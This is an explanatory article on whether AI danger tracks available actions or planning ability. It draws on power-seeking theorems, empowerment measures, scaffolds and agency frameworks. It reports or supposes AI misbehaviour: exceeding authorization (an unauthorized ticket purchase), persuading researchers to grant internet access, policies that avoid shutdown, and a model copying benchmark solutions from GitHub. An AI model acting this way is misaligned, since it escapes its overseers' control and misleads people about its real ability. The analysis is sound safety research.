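# Available Actions and Planning Ability as Sources of AI Risk

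## What do "available actions" and "planning ability" mean, and what is in dispute?

Available actions and planning ability both affect how much harm an AI system could do. Available actions are the things the system can do, such as run code, use the internet, spend money or move machines. Planning ability is how well it chooses and orders its steps. Researchers and regulators treat both as sources of risk but disagree about how much each one matters. One view is that the danger comes mainly from available actions, because a plan does no harm unless someone or something carries it out. The opposing view is that it comes mainly from planning ability, because a good enough planner will find a way to do damage with whatever actions it has, or will gain more.

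### One model, two deployments

A language model is a neural network trained on text that takes in text and produces more of it. The term *model* refers to the trained network by itself. Suppose a company first offers the model to customers as a chat assistant. A customer types a question, the model produces an answer, and the exchange ends. It has changed only what the customer has read.

The company then uses the same model in its own office, without retraining it. Engineers write a *scaffold* (also called a harness), ordinary software that runs the model in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a task and a description of some *tools*, here a shell (a text window for running commands on a computer), an email account and a payment card. The model writes a line of text that names a tool and gives the details of the call. The scaffold reads the line, runs the command or sends the message,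 adds the result to the text so far, and passes all of it back to the model for the next step. The model still only produces text, as it did for the customers, and other software acts on that text.

The shell, the account and the card are *affordances*, resources through which the system can affect the world. The engineers can give the system full or partial use of each. They might let the shell write to only one folder, let the account send mail only within the company, and cap the card at 500 euros. These limits set the system's *permissions*, meaning what the software allows it to do. *Authorization* is what the user or operator has actually asked for or allowed, and it is often narrower. If a manager asks for a train ticket under 100 euros and the system buys a first-class seat for 300, the payment goes through because it is within the system's permissions, even though it wasn't authorized.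 The *breadth of available actions* depends on affordances and permissions together, but not on authorization, because the system can still take a forbidden action if no software blocks it.

Usage of "permissions" varies. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define permissions as the "authorizations" a system has for using its affordances. This definition covers both the card's limit and the manager's wishes, but the train ticket example is a reason to distinguish the two.

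Now suppose the manager asks the system to free up space on a full server. A weak planner deletes the largest folder, which turns out to hold the customer database. A better planner with the same tools and permissions lists the folders, checks which programs rely on them, predicts that losing the database would close the shop, and deletes old log files instead. *Planning ability* is how well a system chooses and carries out sequences of actions towards an objective by predicting their results. It can make a system safer by preventing blunders, as it does here, but it also makes a system with a bad objective more effective, so its overall effect on danger isn't obvious in advance.

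*Capability* is a broader term than planning ability and covers whatever a system can do when someone prompts it well and gives it what it needs, such as translating text or finding software flaws. *Propensity* is what the system tends to do when it has several options. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, illustrates the difference with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. The model had a propensity to refuse requests for harmful content, but users who got round its safeguards showed that it had the capability to produce it.

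### What a system could do, and what it can do here

Sharkey and colleagues define available affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that a system has. They distinguish three kinds of capability by which affordances are counted. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it has now. Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do after using its current affordances to obtain more.

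A trained chatbot that nobody has loaded onto a machine has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but not the contextual capability. Philosophers make a similar distinction for people. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) contrasts the claim that Jian can hit a home run, which can be true while Jian is asleep, with the claim that Jian can hit one on the next pitch. A capability can also be reachable. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but with a web browser it could open a calculator page and get the sum.

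In this scheme, a new tool increases the other two kinds of capability but not absolute capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues therefore call absolute capabilities and affordances orthogonal, meaning that a system's ability and its access can vary independently. They argue that a system needs more auditing as either one grows.

Available actions and planning ability are not fully separate, though, which matters to the dispute. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a single terminal used by researchers. If it is capable enough, it might talk the researchers into giving it internet access. Its contextual capabilities are tiny, but its own ability makes its reachable capabilities large. Sharkey and colleagues also expect available actions to increase with planning ability among very capable systems, because these systems are more attractive to thieves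 and better able to copy themselves elsewhere.

The other leak is the scaffold. Some of the software around a model adds access, as the email tool does. Some of it improves the thinking. In a scaffold called Tree of Thought, one copy of a model proposes several next steps towards an answer, another copy evaluates them, and the program pursues only the promising ones. That is a planning aid, and it gives the system nothing new to act on. Prompts blur the line further. A model with no skill in computer attacks may acquire some from a manual for attack software that somebody pastes into its instructions. Sharkey and colleagues deal with this by counting scaffolding programs as affordances and scaffolding prompts as part of the system's capabilities. It's a workable convention, but an experimenter who "adds a scaffold" may be turning both dials at once. (How much of a system's agency comes from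 the scaffold is a separate question, taken up later.)

This vocabulary now appears in regulation. The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers the most serious risks from such models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its summary that providers must examine propensities and affordances as well as capabilities. Readers who study technology and society may know "affordance" in another sense. Davis (2022), in *'Affordances' for Machine Learning*, uses it for the way a technology's features shape, without determining, what people do with it. In that sense the affordances belong to the technology and its users are people, whereas in AI safety the user is the AI system.

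### Where access enters the argument from power-seeking

The best-known argument that planning is central to AI risk is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which focuses on systems with three properties. They have *advanced capability*, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They engage in *agentic planning*, meaning they have objectives, use models of the world to work out how to reach them, and carry out the resulting plans. They also have *strategic awareness*, meaning those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

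The argument has six steps, each conditional on the ones before. First, by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. Second, there are strong incentives to build and deploy them. Third, systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive enough to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, some of this power-seeking scales up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Sixth, this loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5 per cent in 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later. The argument relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power helps with a very wide range of objectives,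 so a capable planner has a reason to seek it almost whatever its objective is.

Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning deliberately does not assume that a planner has any particular set of opportunities for action. A system that can only answer questions may qualify, and AlphaZero and MuZero, game-playing programs from DeepMind, do qualify. A thermostat doesn't, because it acts without anything like a model of the outcomes. A language model that merely writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it produces the plan in order to bring something about.

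In the definition of advanced capability, by contrast, access is implicit. A system that outperforms the best human hackers at hacking, as opposed to describing hacks, has a network connection. The step about damage likewise concerns *deployed* systems, and people connect a system to things when they deploy it. One of Carlsmith's examples lists both factors together: a system skilled at hacking can spread, a system skilled in science can design a virus, and a system with control over automated weapons can use them. The last system is dangerous because somebody gave it control of the weapons. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critique, compresses the argument into five premises (Possibility, Incentives, Alignment Difficulty, Power-Seeking and Catastrophe), none of which mentions what the system can access.

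Carlsmith discusses access under the heading of controlling circumstances. For example, a computer without an internet connection rules out certain kinds of hacking, and an employer who hires a contractor, Bob, keeps him away from the company bank account. But Carlsmith adds that Bob's abilities matter a lot, because if he were a better hacker, the precaution might fail without the employer knowing. Limits on access therefore work only as long as ability doesn't overcome them. Carlsmith also allows that systems that don't seek power can cause a lot of harm, but says that the power they already have more easily limits it, which implies that access sets the upper limit on the harm these systems can do.

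In a later essay, Carlsmith concedes that his earlier work left the incentives for power-seeking too vague, and he now treats an AI's options as a separate factor. He argues that whether it makes sense for an AI to "go rogue" depends on its chance of success, what it would gain, what it would have to do along the way, how bad failure would be, and how good its best ordinary option is. His example is an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system for about ten million dollars. She has even odds of getting away with it, and would have to live on the run if she did. If someone gave her the password, her odds would improve, though her wishes and intelligence would stay the same. Carlsmith calls shaping such circumstances "option control" and pairs it with "motivation control", which means shaping what the AI cares about.

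He also identifies the assumption under which a system's available options stop mattering. Much of the older literature imagines a superintelligent system that could take over the world very easily and by many different routes. For such a system, the risk of failure hardly matters, and closing off one route leaves the others open. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* explicitly makes a similar simplification by supposing a system that is superhuman at every important task, so that disempowerment follows once the system seeks power. Access seems minor under these assumptions because they already include it. The two sides mainly disagree about whether planning ability brings access with it, and at what level of ability.

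Part of the disagreement is about what "agent" means. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency as observable goal-directed behaviour, so a chess program has it, and agency becomes dangerous only in combination with other capabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counts access, which it calls affordances, as part of agency, along with intelligence and goal-directedness, and holds that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the relevant way. The same paper singles out AIs capable of long-term planning as particularly dangerous, since any plan for taking control of humanity would be complex and slow. These two claims are consistent, because a factor can be necessary without being the one that separates the worst cases from the rest. But whether the claim that danger comes from agency implies anything about access depends on which definition is in use.

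### Three claims that sound alike

"Danger tracks actions more than planning" can mean at least three things.

Claim (a) is that sorting today's systems by access predicts harm better than sorting them by planning ability. If it is right, an insurer who could ask only one question about each deployed system would learn more about its risk by asking what it is connected to than how well it plans. Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* gives two examples that favor this claim. Game-playing agents achieve their goals and clearly need no regulation, while a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians is bad at achieving its goals and poses a serious risk.

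(b) *A little more access adds more danger than a little more planning ability.* This claim compares two changes to a single system, each made with the other factor fixed. It is hard to test because the two factors have no common unit. Nobody knows how much extra planning ability is equivalent to a payment card. The answer also depends on the starting point, since a card adds almost no danger to a system that can't complete an order form.

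(c) *Access is the easier factor to govern.* An operator can read the list of tools and cancel the card the same day. Planning ability is inside a trained network, and people learn about it by testing. Sharkey and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can show that a system is able to do something but cannot conclusively show that it is unable to. For a similar reason, Stix and colleagues focus their proposals for preventing loss of control (people no longer being able to direct, correct or stop a system) on deployment, affordances and permissions, because current understanding of how capabilities and propensities contribute is too limited. This argument for (c) would hold even if planning contributed most of the danger.

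Some of the three claims can be true while others are false. If companies give the best planners the widest access, as they have good commercial reason to do, access will predict harm across systems even if planning causes most of it, so (a) will be true and (b) false. If nearly every office assistant has the same shell, browser and mailbox, access can't predict which ones will do more harm, so (a) fails, but giving them all a payment card might still add more danger than slightly improving their planning. Claim (c) can also be false on its own. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), anyone can write a scaffold for it, and no single operator holds the list of tools.

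Different kinds of evidence are needed for (a) and (b). If an assistant with broad permissions wipes a database, that is some evidence about (a), but weaker than it seems unless we also know how many similar assistants wiped nothing. It is almost no evidence about (b), which requires a comparison that holds one factor fixed.

### Four combinations

Both factors come in degrees, but splitting each into two gives a rough map.

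| | Narrow actions | Broad actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong planning** | A chess engine that searches many moves ahead and can only output a move | A leading language model that works for hours with a shell, an email account and a payment card |
| **Weak planning** | A thermostat that switches the heating on and off | A clean-up script with administrator rights that deletes every file older than thirty days |

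The two sides disagree about the top left and bottom right boxes. If access matters more, a company should worry more about the script than the chess engine, and in this pairing it plainly should. But the chess engine is an unusually favorable example for that side, because it is harmless for two reasons: it can only move pieces, and it models nothing beyond the board. Carlsmith makes the second point about the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which plans well but has no strategic awareness. A model that knows a great deal about people and computers, and that answers questions through one text window, belongs in the same box as the engine. Its actions are nearly as narrow, but it could represent the person reading its answers and what that person is able to do for it. If narrow actions are enough to make a strong planner safe, they must be enough to make this model safe too.

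## How do available actions and planning combine to set what a system can bring about?

A plan is a sequence of actions, so a simple way to combine the two factors is to count the sequences open to a system. A system that chooses among *b* actions at each of *d* steps has *b*ᵈ possible sequences. With five actions, that makes 25 sequences for two steps and 9,765,625 for ten.

Numbers that grow this fast are easier to handle as logarithms. The logarithm of *b*ᵈ is *d* log *b*, the product of the plan's length, *d*, and log *b*, which measures the breadth of available actions. In base 2, the result is in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of sequences. If *b* is 1, log *b* is zero, so a system that can do only one thing at each step has only one possible sequence, however long it runs.

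In this formula, the number of steps seems to matter more than the number of actions. Five actions and ten steps give 23.2 bits. Doubling the steps gives 46.4 bits, while doubling the actions gives only 33.2, and it would take 25 actions per step to match the longer sequence. This is a poor argument for the importance of planning, because *d* only counts the steps a system takes, and a script can take thousands of steps without planning any of them. The formula also counts sequences separately when they end in the same place, such as left-then-right and right-then-left.

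### From sequences to outcomes

*Empowerment* is a measure that counts action sequences as different only if their results differ. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a general-purpose drive for artificial agents. In effect, an agent with this drive would keep its options open when nothing else determined its choice.

The definition comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. Treat a sequence of *n* actions as the message, and what the agent's sensor shows *n* steps later as the signal that arrives. The mutual information between them, I(A; S), is the number of bits that the sensor reading reveals, on average, about which sequence the agent chose. This depends on how often the agent chooses each sequence. Empowerment is the largest value that any way of choosing could produce, which engineers call the capacity of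 the channel:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the action sequence, p(a) is the probability of choosing each sequence, and S is the later sensor reading. An agent has zero empowerment if its hundred actions all lead to the same reading, and one bit if it has two buttons that reliably open two distinguishable rooms. If each button opens the wrong room one time in ten, empowerment drops to about 0.53 bits. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when chance plays no part, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

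Klyubin and colleagues work this out for an agent on an infinite square grid. At each step it moves one cell in any of four directions or stays put, and its sensor reports its position. In *n* steps it can reach 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells, which is 25 cells for three steps and 221 for ten. Specifying one of the almost ten million ten-step sequences takes 23.2 bits, but specifying one of the 221 positions they lead to takes only 7.8.

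Without the moves left and right, the agent can reach only 21 cells in ten steps, fewer than it can reach in three steps with the full set of actions. Taking 110 steps would bring the total back to 221, but all of those cells would lie on one line, and the agent would never reach the cell immediately to its left. The total also depends on which moves are removed. Without left and back, the agent also has three actions, but it can reach 66 cells in ten steps.

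| Actions left | Ten-step sequences | Cells within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Four moves and staying put | 9,765,625 | 221 |
| Forward, right and staying put | 59,049 | 66 |
| Forward, back and staying put | 59,049 | 21 |

What an agent can bring about depends as much on its surroundings as on its available moves. On an open grid, five steps can reach 61 cells, or 5.93 bits. When Klyubin and colleagues add a box that the agent can push and see, the same moves give up to 7.79 bits in five steps near the box, or about 220 results, because the box's final position is now part of the result. Without the box, the agent would need ten steps to get that many.

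Empowerment doesn't depend on how well the agent chooses. Its definition takes the maximum over every way of choosing actions, and Salge and colleagues note that this assumes a controller free to act, whatever strategy the agent actually follows. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same point about people, using the maximising choice to score a situation rather than to predict what anyone in it will do. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a measure of what is possible at the interface between an agent and its environment. Empowerment therefore measures the actions available over a given number of steps. A superb planner and an agent that moves at random have the same empowerment in the same cell, and planning ability affects only how much of it each can use.

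### Carrying out the plan

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, all of which must work, and each succeeds or fails independently. If each step works 90 per cent of the time, the plan works about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99 per cent per step, it works about 82 per cent of the time. But if the plan needs an action that the system can't take and has no substitute for, the plan always fails, however reliable the other steps are.

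*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same idea to AI agents but measures a task's length by how long a person needs to do it. If the risk of failure per minute of human work is constant, success falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The tasks it completes 80 per cent of the time are then about a third as long. Ord later concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success curves can't show whether it does, because they pool different tasks. If some tasks are easy throughout and others are hard throughout, attempts at the hard ones mostly fail early, so the average risk among the remaining attempts falls even though the risk within each task is constant. The figures of 12 and 82 per cent illustrate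 how errors compound and are not forecasts for any particular system.

They also assume one try per step. If the system can recognise a failed step and repeat it once, a step that works 90 per cent of the time will work 99 per cent of the time, and the plan's chance of success rises from 12 to 82 per cent. This gain depends on both factors, because the system has to notice the failure and the step has to be repeatable. A system can rerun a search, for example, but it can't unsend an email. Most calculations of empowerment leave out such corrections because they have the agent choose its whole sequence of actions in advance. Salge and colleagues report an example in which letting the agent react to feedback raises its empowerment.

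### Why neither factor has a fixed share

How much a new action adds depends on the planner and on what the action does. Suppose the 20-step plan needs a payment, and the system has no card. Giving it a card raises the chance of success from zero to 12 per cent if the system is 90 per cent reliable at each step, and from zero to 82 per cent if it is 99 per cent reliable. If both systems can already do the task and a new tool shortens it from 20 steps to five, the weaker system goes from 12 to 59 per cent, and the stronger one only from 82 to 95. So access to an action matters more for good planners when the plan can't work without it, but not necessarily when the action only makes the plan easier.

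Nobody can divide what a system can bring about between its available actions and its planning, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. A system that chooses between two actions at each of five steps has 32 possible sequences, or 5 bits. Increasing these to four actions and ten steps gives it 20 bits. Whichever change is made first adds 5 of the 15 extra bits and the other adds 10, so the share due to each depends on the order.

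A statement like "access makes up 70 per cent of this system's danger" therefore has no clear meaning. Claims (a) and (b) are still meaningful because they compare different systems, or particular changes to one system, rather than divide up a single total.

### Does a good planner look for more options?

In the calculations so far, a system's planning had no effect on its set of actions. According to the argument from power-seeking, a capable planner will try to enlarge that set. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a well-known mathematical version of this idea.

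They use Markov decision processes, a standard model of choice over time. It has a finite list of states, actions that move the agent between them (sometimes with an element of chance), and a reward function that gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state as how well an optimal policy would do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

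POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from state s onwards. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't change it. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, which rises to 2/3 for a state from which the agent can settle in the better of two states.

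Their central result is that a state with more options has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. "More options" means that the paths open from one state include a copy of the paths open from the other, once the states have been relabelled. "Most" means that, across all the ways of reassigning the same rewards among the states, at least as many favour the state with more options as favour the other. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game ends when Pac-Man is killed by a nearby ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple, and these endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best ending in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit is the best in the other four, where Pac-Man has to avoid the ghost to reach it.

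Under certain conditions, optimal policies also tend to keep options open. Turner and colleagues prove that policies that are optimal for average reward over the long run tend to end up in larger sets of final states. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so these policies tend to avoid it.

Under these conditions, the theorems show that a perfect planner has a reason to take extra options for most reward functions, in the sense defined above, but not that it can get them. In the model, the action that leads to the larger set of states is already available to the agent. Even then, moving to the state with more POWER isn't always optimal. In one small example, a move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 is optimal for only a third of reward functions, and a move to a state with a POWER of 2/3 is optimal for the rest, because going through the higher-POWER state is usually a detour.

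Turner and colleagues also discuss what happens when the planner isn't perfect. You could buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. Their example has five end states, two on the left and three on the right. Both on the left are easy to reach. On the right, one is easy, and each of the other two requires a single correct action out of an astronomically large number. They then calculate POWER from the best policy that the agent knows, and no longer from the optimal one. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no discounting, the values are:

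| What the agent knows | At the start | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| How to reach the three easy end states | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| How to reach all five | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The available actions are the same in every row. Better knowledge raises the agent's power at the start from 0.50 to 0.83. An agent that knows the three easy states has more power on the left, but one that knows all five has more on the right. An option that a system can't find adds nothing to what it can do, so the range of actions that matters in practice depends partly on how well the system plans.

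### Objections to the theorems

The theorems assume that a system acts optimally and observes everything relevant. Real systems aren't optimal and rarely observe everything relevant. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli show that a weaker condition than optimality is enough. They call a decision procedure *retargetable* if it has an adjustable setting, such as a goal, and any setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has a rearranged version that leads to the larger set. For example, a procedure that picks an ending at random is retargetable, but one that always walks into the ghost isn't. If a procedure is retargetable, most of its settings lead to the larger set.

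That reply works, but the random case shows its drawback. A random agent usually ends up in the larger set simply because the set is larger, and nobody would say that it seeks power. The result is a count of settings and doesn't show which ones training will produce.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, whereas the risk depends on the goals that their choices lead to. Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a person who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Swapping the values the person places on those two acts would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have become one. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think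 it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. The theorems don't establish how hard it is.

Thorstad also offers a counterexample called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. The agent counts sheep in these states and can never leave the network. If the network is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Either this is an easy solution to the problem of shutdown, or a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

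*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a more limited claim, treating power as the range of probabilities that an agent can give to different outcomes. If one choice keeps every possibility that another does and adds more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take it. If the choice widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to take it, even at some risk. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no such measure of power can rank all of them without information about the agent's goals. Ranking choices by power predicts more about an agent's behavior when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power.

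Tarsney's version seems the safest to rely on. It implies that a good planner has a reason to accept wider access when doing so requires little sacrifice. Planning ability and available actions will therefore tend to increase together if wider access is within reach. The version doesn't establish how often that access will be within reach, or how much harm the planner would do with it.

### What the counts leave out

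Neither empowerment nor POWER gives extra weight to outcomes that are bad for people. Suppose a system has 1,000 actions, each with a different result, which gives it 9.97 bits of empowerment over one step. Taking away one action lowers this by about 0.001 bits. But if that action deletes a company's database and all its backups, taking it away may remove most of the danger.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv observe in *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, that one wrong action can be disastrous for the animal that takes it. Their measure can reflect that kind of disaster, because a dead agent's actions all have the same effect and its empowerment falls to zero. But an agent can delete someone else's database without losing any empowerment.

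Effects the agent can't sense don't count either. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neuron in your brain that you can make fire. A neurosurgeon might notice that you control it, but it adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive the result. Leaving out such effects makes sense for a robot's internal drive, but a system can do damage it never detects. An analyst could replace the agent's sensor with a full record of the world, but would then have to decide which differences matter. If the record for the grid includes every move, all 9,765,625 ten-step sequences count as different results, even though the agent ends up in one of only 221 cells.

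A measure of danger has to weigh each outcome by its harm:

expected harm = sum over outcomes of (harm × probability that the system causes it)

Available actions determine which of these probabilities can be above zero. Their size depends on planning ability and the system's objective. Suppose losing the database would cost a million euros. A weak planner that deletes it by mistake in 1 per cent of its jobs has an expected cost of 10,000 euros per job. A better planner that makes the mistake in 0.01 per cent of jobs has an expected cost of 100 euros per job. An equally good planner whose objective required deleting the database could have an expected cost close to a million euros. If none of the three has permission to delete the database or a way round that restriction, the expected cost is zero for all of them.

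## How much of a system's agency comes from its scaffold and permissions?

A scaffold carries out a model's tool calls and controls how often the model runs, what text it receives and which of its commands take effect. The system's agency therefore comes partly from the model and partly from the software around it. This matters for claim (c), that access is the easier factor to govern, because a deployer can change the scaffold far more easily than the model.

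### The agent loop

Take the manager who asks an office assistant to free up space on a full server. The scaffold and the model handle the request in a cycle:

1. The scaffold sends the model the developer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the manager's request.
2. The model returns some reasoning and a tool call, here a shell command that lists the folders by size.
3. The scaffold checks the call against the system's permissions. It then runs the command, refuses it, or holds it until a person approves.
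4. The scaffold returns the result, or an error message, and the model writes its next call with the list of folders in front of it.
5. The cycle stops when the model writes an answer with no tool call in it, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

The model keeps nothing from one turn of the cycle to the next. Its memory is the growing text, which the scaffold stores and sends again each time. Every model can take in only so much text, so in a long job the scaffold has to drop the oldest results, replace them with a summary, or let the model save notes to a file and read them back.

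The simplest version of this loop is called ReAct. METR (2026), an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, uses it alongside a more elaborate scaffold, Triframe. Before each action, Triframe has one copy of the model give advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. It then carries out only the top-rated action. OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial coding scaffolds are simpler than Triframe. Codex is close to ReAct with a better file editor, and Claude Code is a simple loop that can start extra copies of the model to search code or plan.

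### Persistence, competence and access

A scaffold supplies persistence when it keeps a system working on one task and carries results forward. *Battery-Sim-Agent* (2026) tests a system that estimates a battery's physical properties by running simulations over 15 rounds and comparing the results with measurements. With a 32-billion-parameter model and the full scaffold, the system's average error was 3.3 per cent. Removing the scaffold's record of earlier rounds raised the error to 32.9 per cent. Keeping the record but switching to a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family gave an error of 30.1 per cent. Removing the record therefore reduced accuracy about as much as switching to the smaller model, though the test had only eight cases.

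More memory isn't always better. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested a ReAct loop and a scaffold with added memory on long tasks. The added memory helped none of the ten models and hurt six, likely because a ReAct loop already passes the earlier steps back to the model, so the extra notes took effort and added little.

The scaffold also seems to affect when a system gives up. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on the same 50 command-line tasks. Systems that got stuck tended to stop under the Goose scaffold, but under OpenHands-SDK they were more likely to submit a plausible but wrong solution or run out of turns. The researchers classified 14 of the 100 attempts under OpenHands-SDK as ending in a plausible but wrong solution, and none of those under Goose. The pattern was similar for both models, which suggests that it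 comes from the scaffold.

Scaffolds can also make a system more competent without giving it more access, as Tree of Thought does. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had AI systems write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and tested the model with them on questions about what people believe and want. Every scaffold substantially improved the small model's score, and many raised it above that of the full-size GPT-5.4 with no scaffold. A scaffold based on human design did better still.

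The scaffold also contributes access, such as a network connection, and a coding benchmark has incidentally measured its effect. In SWE-Bench Pro, systems fix real problems in public software projects, and the official fixes are often available online. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) reports that one leading model copied the official solution from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks, so about a third of the successes had depended on network access.

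### Agency as a property of the whole system

Because the loop, memory and tools come from outside the model, many researchers attribute agency to the model and scaffold together. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four features that increase a system's agency, especially in combination. The system can reach a goal without being told how (underspecification). Its actions affect the world without a person in between (directness of impact). It acts as if it had a particular objective (goal-directedness). It makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period (long-term planning).

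Directness of impact and long-term planning correspond closely to the two sides of the dispute, and a deployer can change how direct a system's impact is without changing how well it plans. Suppose a system plans a month of purchases and a clerk places the orders. If the company replaces the clerk with a payment tool, the system's impact becomes direct, but its planning ability stays the same.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) makes a similar separation. Its four dimensions are autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (roughly, how much the system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. It uses these to draw up "agentic profiles" of four systems: AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, a Waymo self-driving car, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet *with tool use*. The last profile covers the model together with its tools, so the same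 model without them would have a different entry.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design a system to run without its user, which they can choose separately from its capability. At the paper's five levels, the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper illustrates each level with the same model, tools and request, so that only the user's part changes. It uses "agency" to mean the capacity to form and carry out an intention. Having few tools restricts that capacity, so a system that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about factory robots, which work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them.

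*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing an agent's autonomy by inspecting the code that runs it, which is cheaper and safer than running the agent. The method scores the code on impact and oversight, and the paper demonstrates it on AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building agents. But neither score measures how well the model plans, so an inspector who reads only the scaffold's code would miss an improvement that came from a new model.

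Philosophers have also proposed profiles of agency. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* uses eight dimensions, including autonomy (starting actions unprompted) and temporal coherence (coordinating earlier actions with later ones, as in planning). His main example is a video recommender, which scores high on goal-directedness. It scores low to moderate on autonomy because it acts only when a user prompts it, and low to moderate on temporal coherence partly because it has no lasting memory. A scaffold could supply the prompt with a timer and the memory with a file of notes. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) also lists planning and autonomy separately among seven capacities, and defines autonomy as exercising the other six without outside control.

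The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini give the scaffold a larger role. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), they discuss systems whose software calls a language model repeatedly and stores goals and plans as ordinary sentences. They argue that such a system functions as though it had beliefs and desires, because it makes and revises plans based on what it has stored. They consider it safer than many alternatives, partly because people can read those sentences. But if the model does most of its planning internally, the stored text may contain only part of the plan.

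All these accounts distinguish the actions available to a system from its ability to plan, and most distinguish supervision from both. These distinctions are useful, but definitions can't establish how much each part contributes to agency. It can be correct to call the whole system an agent even if the model contributes nearly all of that agency.

### The case that planning has moved into the model

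Much of an early system's planning and self-correction came from its scaffold, which split a task into parts and prompted the model to check its work and try again after an error. Developers now train models to do these things without being told. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the choices that led to success. If the tasks take dozens of tool calls, the model can learn to divide up a goal, order the calls and recover from mistakes.

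*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes one such training pipeline, intended to teach the model long-horizon planning. *KLong* (2026), which trains models for extremely long tasks, states that scaffold methods that leave the model unchanged, such as managing what text it receives, help with long tasks but "do not improve agents' intrinsic long-horizon abilities".

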